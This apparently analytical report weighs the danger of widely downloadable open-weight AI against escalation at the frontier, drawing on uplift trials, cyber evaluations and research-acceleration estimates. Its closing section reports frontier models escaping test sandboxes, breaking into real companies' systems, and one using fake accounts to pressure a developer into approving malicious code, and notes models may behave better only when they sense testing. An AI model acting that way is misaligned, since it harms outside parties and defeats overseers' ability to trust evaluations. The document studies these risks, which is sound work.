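A limited release makes it harder to date when the lag begins. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could now get a similar ability to build complete exploits from GLM-5.3, which has much weaker model safeguards. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.3 is still five points behind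 Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, but a later model can cross the same dangerous threshold as the leader without being as capable.

Followers also hold models back, as Moonshot did with its weights for about a month. The gap between companies could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap between their public models. The date a model becomes available to download matters for misuse by the public, but the private models on both sides matter more for a race between developers.

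### How capability spreads

**Open release** reaches the most people and requires only one developer's decision. The strongest models need more expensive hardware than a home computer, so their capabilities take longer to reach home users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a 2025 analysis found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A capability might therefore reach well-equipped groups after some months and hobbyists several months later.

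**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a company learn from a model it can't copy. It is also common among developers of open-weight models. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's Qwen-32B that it had trained on answers from its own, much larger R1 model. A distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collected, so it may do well on the tasks they cover and poorly on others. Outsiders can't distill a model until they can use it, so a developer can prevent distillation by keeping the model private. Once the developer sells access, any customer can collect answers for training unless the developer notices.

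**Theft of weights** could eliminate the lag, even for a model its developer never meant to release. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. A government that stole weights would have less reason to publish them, so its theft might give the model to one strong actor rather than to many weak ones. The thief would still need enough compute to run the model.

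**Published methods** spread know-how even without model weights. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The release showed that such a model was possible, though OpenAI kept most of its training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI describes as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published a paper on its training method, which saved other developers much of the trial and error.

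**Cheaper training** lets developers with smaller budgets reach a given level of capability. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, used about a fifth of the training compute that GPT-4 did less than three years earlier, yet it scores 20 points higher. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with about an eleventh of the compute, although the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. These comparisons overstate the saving if the later developer distilled a stronger model, because another company had already paid to train that model.

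**Cheaper use** lets people who already have access to a model do more with it. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. At list prices, one of AISI's long attempts at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro had failed through bad luck, but not if it couldn't do one of the steps at all.

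### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why cheaper training may not close the gap. When the compute needed for a given performance falls, more actors can afford that performance, which they call the access effect. But every actor can also get more performance from the compute it already has, which they call the performance effect.

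Suppose a large developer can spend $1 billion on training, a small one can spend $10 million, and training then becomes ten times more efficient. The small developer can now train a model that used to cost $100 million, while the large one can train a model that would have cost $10 billion. Both can train better models than before, but the large developer can still spend a hundred times as much on its model.

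Pilz and colleagues therefore expect that the biggest investors in compute will discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before those capabilities spread to others. They want these investors to test their models for new risks and share what they find, and they want governments to prepare for when many actors have such models. The biggest investors are concentrated in the United States. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China.

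The argument is strongest when everyone benefits from the same improvements. If a leader keeps a better training method secret, only the leader gains. Open release, distillation and theft favour followers by letting them avoid some or all of the cost of training.

The leader's advantage also disappears on any task that both its model and a follower's can do perfectly, even if the leader's model is more capable in general. If teaching someone to make a known weapon were such a task, the follower's model would be as dangerous for that purpose as the leader's.

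### What a constant lag means

A lag in months doesn't show how much more the leader can do, because that also depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every D months and the follower is always L months behind. The follower is then where the leader was L months ago, and the leader is ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software (METR, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, the leading model can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as a model four months behind can, and about 3.9 times as long as a model seven months behind can.

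To see how this develops, imagine a leader whose model can do 24-hour tasks today.

| | Task length today | Task length in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 24 hours | 242 hours |
| Follower, four months behind | 11 hours | 112 hours |
| Follower, seven months behind | 6 hours | 63 hours |

With a steady lag, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but the follower ends the year able to do far longer tasks than the leader can do today. The ratio depends on the pace of progress. If task length took twice as long to double, a leader four months ahead could do tasks only about 1.5 times as long as the follower's.

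These factors are rough, because the lags and the doubling time come from different tests. Open-weight models might be further behind on METR's long tasks than on the benchmarks in Epoch's index. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* provides a partial check because it reports both the lag and the doubling time for the same set of hacking tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier, and task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the leader was ahead by a factor of 2. Combining the same lag with METR's doubling time would have given a factor of 3.

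How long a model is allowed to work can matter as much as its age. In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours at first, but 10.5 hours when the researchers let it work longer on the tasks it had failed. That gain is larger than the leader's advantage over GLM-5. An attacker who lets an older model work longer might therefore match one who runs a newer model briefly, although the newer model can also be given more time.

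### Today's frontier and tomorrow's downloads

If the lag between closed and open-weight models stays close to its present length, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best within a year. The top score on Epoch's general index was about 159 in late April 2026. By November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. That increase was almost twice the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in the spring. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5.2 would appear in the first half of 2027.

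The risk from wide diffusion therefore follows the risk from frontier escalation after a delay. Extending the lag from four months to seven would give defenders three more months with each new capability before it spread, but it would still spread. If the leaders stopped advancing, widely available capability would keep rising until the followers caught up, and then level off.

The lag could shrink or grow. A single theft could erase it for one model. It could grow if the leaders kept their best models private, leaving followers nothing new to distil, or if those models sped up the leaders' own research. The public might then get less capable systems for a time, while a few companies moved further ahead with models that outsiders could not examine.

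## What is the case that wide diffusion is the greater danger?

The case that wide diffusion is the greater danger is that nobody can take back a dangerous AI model once its weights are public, and that a few people who want mass deaths could then be enough to cause them. Biological weapons are the main worry, because an epidemic could kill millions and a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software fix. But the evidence that AI would help people make such weapons is mixed. In trials, AI has helped novices a great deal with biology questions on a computer, but it is much less clear that it helps them with laboratory work.

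### The steps of the argument

Open-weight models lack the monitoring and enforceable refusals that help developers of closed models prevent misuse. Kim's *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026) adds that refusal training changes a model's behavior without deleting its knowledge, so anyone who removes the refusals can access that knowledge.

A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that most defences designed for closed models fail for open ones, mainly because anyone can download the weights anonymously.

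The rest of the argument is arithmetic. Let n be the number of people who can run a model, a the share of them who attempt a mass attack in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year is:

n × a × s

Suppose 10 million people can run the model and one in a million of them attempts an attack each year, for a total of ten attempts a year. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, there will be one successful attack per century on average. If AI raises the success rate to one in ten, there will be one per year, even with the same number of malicious people. To raise the success rate that much, AI has to help with the step that defeats most attackers. Help with the easier steps would hardly matter, as in Sandberg and Nelson's chain model.

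The safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the model safeguards of two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a company that learns of such a flaw can fix its own service for everyone who uses it, whereas it can't fix copies that other people run.

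Developers might make open-weight models safer by filtering dangerous material out of their training data. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers did this with a small model. The model scored close to chance on tests of hazardous biological knowledge, kept its general abilities, and still did poorly after further training on the missing subject. However, it could use dangerous information that a user supplied, and no defence the researchers tried withstood every attack. If filtering worked for large models, it would weaken the case that wide diffusion is the greater danger where future releases are concerned, but not for the models people have already downloaded.

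### Who makes the argument

In August 2025, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched a project on how malicious actors could get AI and whether existing non-proliferation and arms control frameworks could help stop them. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025) names autonomous weapons and open-source language models as its two case studies. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, also published by UNIDIR, Lopez Conte (2026) argues that policy has not kept pace with the spread of these models among malicious non-state actors.

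The Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and others, in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack, which are useful because there are so few cases to learn from. Because the paper focuses on how an attack might happen, it supports the claim that diffusion is dangerous more than the claim that diffusion is a greater danger than escalation at the frontier.

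The February forum post comes closer to that claim. It criticises an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for never mentioning open-weight models, although most of the defences he proposes assume that bad actors can't get the weights. The post also extends the argument beyond terrorism. It argues that even if the leading companies learned to control their own systems, many other people would run open-weight models with few precautions and could lose control of them. It also says that authoritarian governments already use open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance.

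In reply to a similar criticism, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said that closed models would be far enough ahead to neutralise the threat. In that scenario, a minor laboratory might release an open-weight model in 2028 that matched the closed frontier of February 2027. Kokotajlo expects that by then much more capable systems would probably detect a terrorist group building a biological weapon, or would know how to limit the damage. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could set up alone or in time.

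In reply, Kokotajlo treats frontier escalation as the remedy for diffusion. That remedy works only if the leaders' systems are far ahead and under control, and if governments are willing to use them to counter diffusion. Until then, there would be years in which nobody could reliably stop people with open-weight models.

### What open-weight models do when asked to help with an attack

Government testers at AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it helped to develop exploits and carry out attacks without any pushback. It was much less capable than the best closed models of its time.

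The institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and scored how far each model got towards a working exploit. They also had the models attack a simulated company network. To measure the American models' full ability, they turned off the safeguards those models have in public use.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploits | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
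| Flaws exploited to take full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model succeeded in six or seven. An unreliable model can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Real attackers might get fewer attempts, since repeated failures could alert the target. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had initial access.

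The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap in hacking ability. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so training on its models' answers would pass on little of that skill. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models can also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. But any delay was short in this case, because Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges within months.

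The other open-weight model in the table, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did no better on refusals. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both good and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

These evaluations are good evidence that the leading open-weight models will help anyone who asks, but weaker evidence of how much harm an attacker could do with that help. The harm also depends on how capable the model is and whether the attacker can do what the model can't.

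### How much AI helps novices with biology

In biology, practical laboratory work may be the step where most attackers fail. Researchers have run several controlled trials on whether AI helps untrained people, and the results depend heavily on the task.

The largest gains are on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite model safeguards. But the novices still failed most of the time, with success rates of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, according to the blog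 post *Novice Uplift*. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests the novices weren't using them as well as they could.

The gains mostly disappeared in the largest trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

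The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps, and did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a substantial one. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

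Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish, overestimating both what novices could do and how much AI would help them.

The UK's AISI reached a less reassuring conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory procedure for recreating a virus. AISI's studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. These findings may be compatible with the more reassuring ones, because a person can write a workable procedure and then fail to carry it out. *Artificial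 intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such studies directly, since they measure different parts of the work.

Trials that deal more directly with weapons have had mixed results for biology. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found that the models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4. A much larger study of attack planning found less benefit from AI. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically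 significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who used AI from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test. A content filter would not have stopped someone who had downloaded the weights. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' scores are informed guesses about whether an attack would work.

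The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which the developer, Reflection, gave novices five hours to plan the recreation of a dangerous virus using one of two open-weight models, Kimi K3 or Reflection's own Beam. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and included a major outlier, and the result was not statistically significant.

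The trials don't show that AI has removed the hardest step for novices, but they don't rule out that it will. Open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year, so anyone can probably now download a more capable model than the mid-2025 ones used in the eight-week trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials every six months for this sort of reason, and says it's unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world.

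Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that lone actors will gain mainly information, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use it. Insiders at laboratories are a separate danger because they can get past checks that stop outsiders. If groups and insiders are the more relevant actors, n in the formula is much smaller than the number of people who can run a model, but s is much higher for each actor.

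### What terrorists and hackers have done so far

Organised groups have begun to use AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) says that Boko Haram, an Islamist group based in Nigeria, has integrated AI into both combat and daily operations. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), FAR.AI's account of an event it held alongside the UN General Assembly, says that terrorists increasingly use language models to develop weapons and plan attacks.

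This is evidence that malicious people will adopt AI when it is useful, but not that AI lets them kill on a new scale. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A group that gets better at both could kill more people over time without ever causing a catastrophe.

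Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, goes further and argues that the warnings are themselves harmful. In his view, exaggerated fears about technology helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and officials are repeating the mistake with AI. This history is a reason to keep watching for ordinary attacks, but it can't show that new technology will stay unimportant, because AI can do things that no tool of the 1990s could.

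A test came from hacking in October 2026, when PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

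By 26 October, five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A leak of two critical flaws in such common software is close to the worst case that people who fear diffusion describe, so the lack of reported mass attacks counts against the idea that AI makes them immediate. But five days is a short time, and quiet break-ins may go unnoticed for weeks. Defenders also had the advantage of finding the flaws first.

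### Would small disasters come first?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks society can wait and see. In August 2026, he argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people resist preparing for a disaster but react strongly after a small one. In his view, AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and an attack that kills two people instead of one would lead governments to ban whatever they blamed. He expects hacking to follow the same course, with perhaps billions of dollars in damage and then a crackdown.

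The record of bioterrorism gives him some support. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Small attacks are much more common than large ones, so the first attack with significant help from AI would probably be small.

Alexander thinks the best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. He thinks this is less likely, because AI should also make attacks more frequent, and because hacking alone would probably get the public's attention.

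An example with invented numbers shows how much that reply matters. Suppose AI makes attacks twice as effective every four months. The improvement would then grow from twofold to thousandfold in about three years. If attempts happen at random, once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance that none happens in those three years to provide a warning. If AI makes attempts four times as frequent, that chance falls to 9%.

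The bigger weakness is that a ban could stop new releases, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. If the first attack used a six-month-old model, a better open-weight model would probably be on thousands of computers by then. Waiting for a small disaster before banning releases therefore works only if the models available by then aren't good enough to cause a large one.

Alexander wants to save political effort for the danger of superintelligent AI, which he thinks would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond. He also values open-weight models because they let people use AI that no company controls, and he thinks their defenders deserve a chance to show that they can manage the risk.

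### Can defenders keep up?

More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter in July 2026 supporting open-weight AI. According to Alexander, their position is that bad people will get such models whatever the law says, so good people need them for defence. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and he doesn't think the letter really addressed this problem.

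One case directly supports the letter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI models tried to break in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defenses.

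Both points can be true because defenders differ so much. A technology company can start using a new model within hours. It may even need an open-weight model, since a closed model that refuses hacking tasks could also refuse to help someone investigate a break-in. But a hospital with old software and few technical staff gains little from a model it can download for free.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can't stop dangerous abilities from spreading for long, so they should use the capability lag, the time before those abilities spread, to help slower defenders prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience to non-proliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would strengthen the defences that attackers have to get past, such as email filters against fraud, rather than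 rely on keeping AI out of attackers' hands.

Unlike secrecy, this approach also protects against stolen models and attackers who don't use AI. But somebody has to do the work in the time available. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to patch a web browser but far too short to replace a hospital's equipment or build factories for vaccines and protective masks, so preparation for those dangers has to begin before the capability appears.

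AI might make some defensive work much faster. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude has written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In some cases it first had to fix flaws it had found. Such proofs once took experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

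A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including ones that a future model might otherwise find, whereas a patch removes only one. However, a proof covers only the properties that someone chose to prove, sometimes only for inputs up to a set size, and it doesn't protect people who keep running the old version. In addition, 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software.

Nothing similar exists for biology. Nobody can update the human immune system overnight, and a defence such as screening orders for synthetic DNA works only if nearly every supplier takes part. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* takes a middle position, proposing that a model be opened only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. Ready patches might count as such evidence for a hacking model, but it is hard to say what would count for a model that could help to start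 an epidemic.

### When diffusion would be the greater danger

Diffusion would have to combine cheap attacks, slow defence and a lack of warning to outweigh the danger from the frontier. **Cheap attack** means that AI gets ordinary groups past the hardest step with a model they can download. **Slow defence** means that the model stays dangerous long after its release. Multiplying the earlier formula by t, the number of years until defences catch up, gives the expected number of successful attacks in that time:

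n × a × s × t

With ten attempts a year and a one-in-ten success rate, the world could expect an average of 0.5 successful attacks if defences took six months and five if they took five years. **No warning** means that the first successful attack is a catastrophe, or that smaller attacks come first but governments can't act on them because the weights are already public.

Hacking comes close to meeting the first condition but mostly fails the third, because small attacks happen constantly and people notice them. Well-run companies defend themselves quickly, but many hospitals and utilities are slow to do so, so the most likely result is a lot of costly damage. A catastrophe would probably require many essential systems to fail together.

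The situation in biology is nearly the reverse. Defence is slow, and attacks are rare enough that a serious one could come without a smaller one before it. It is still unclear whether AI makes such an attack easier, and no one has run the trial that would help most to answer this. The trial would give people who already have some training a current open-weight model, with its refusals removed, in a secure laboratory. It would then measure how much further they got on harmless stand-in tasks than a similar group without AI.

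## What is the case that frontier escalation is the greater danger?

Defenders usually have some months to study a dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it. The developer that first builds the ability gets no such warning. People who consider frontier escalation the greater danger expect a catastrophe to begin at the frontier, in one of three ways. A developer could lose control of a system it doesn't understand, the people in charge of the leading system could use it to seize power, or a state losing the race could attack the one winning it.

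### Losing control of AI that builds better AI

AI research includes a lot of repetitive work, such as adjusting settings, running tests and comparing results. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes what might happen if AI took over the research. Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought, thinks that fewer than a hundred people may be responsible for the field's biggest innovations. If a model could match them, its developer could run thousands or millions of copies. The copies would design a better model, and copies of that model would design the next, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement.

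Faster progress is more worrying because nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its weights. Developers depend heavily on how it behaves in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. If AI systems also did most of the design work, people would understand each model less well than the last, and a harmful aim could pass from one model to its successors. Davidson worries most about speed, because progress would be fastest when caution mattered most.

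In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that only the leading laboratories could start this process, because current open-weight models are not capable enough to improve themselves and smaller laboratories lack the compute to use them for serious AI research. danielms's employer serves open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion.

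The point about compute holds up fairly well, though. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). At that rate, a thousand researchers would use $600 million of AI in 250 working days, excluding the cost of training new models. Few organisations could pay for that. But a government that stole a leading model's weights might have enough compute to do research with them, and the cost of any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

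Whether self-improvement would run away depends on whether each round comes faster than the last. Suppose the first round takes six months. If every later round takes 20% less time than the one before, ten rounds take about 27 months. If every round takes six months, ten rounds take five years. If every later round takes 20% longer than the one before, they take about 13 years. Better AI researchers shorten the rounds, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lengthens them.

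Davidson considers limited compute the strongest reason to expect a slowdown, because even brilliant AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Others think AI will run short of data about the real world. Davidson finds this less convincing for AI research, because the laboratories produce much of the relevant data in their own work.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several versions of the estimate, most of which use Anthropic's own variant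 of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

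The loss-of-control argument depends more on the cause of the acceleration than on its size. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

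A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. METR's baseline period already includes about a year of such models, so reasoning models can't easily explain the new acceleration, but a more recent change of method might. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

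If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra expects methods to be improving two to three times as fast as before.

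Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of compute grows no faster than before, the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of labour. Labour must then become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

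OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with such a large factor. When researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.9 times as fast, assuming it needed every kind of task in fixed proportions. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work. However, OpenAI's agents may be less useful than Anthropic's, and an agent that fails a task can still save someone time.

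In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, which can be true even if progress is not speeding up.

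Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August risk report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met it, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because only the first is about a particular model.

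### Frontier models that broke into real systems

In 2026, several frontier models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered Hugging Face's systems. Nine days later, after searching records of its own tests, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

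In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case it had missed, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. It then searched about 481 million more records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to conceal what they were doing.

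Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to training that left the models prone to motivated reasoning and willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The UK's AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain what the model did during testing. Its task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

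Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. If awareness is the reason, good results in later tests would reveal little about how the models behave outside testing.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

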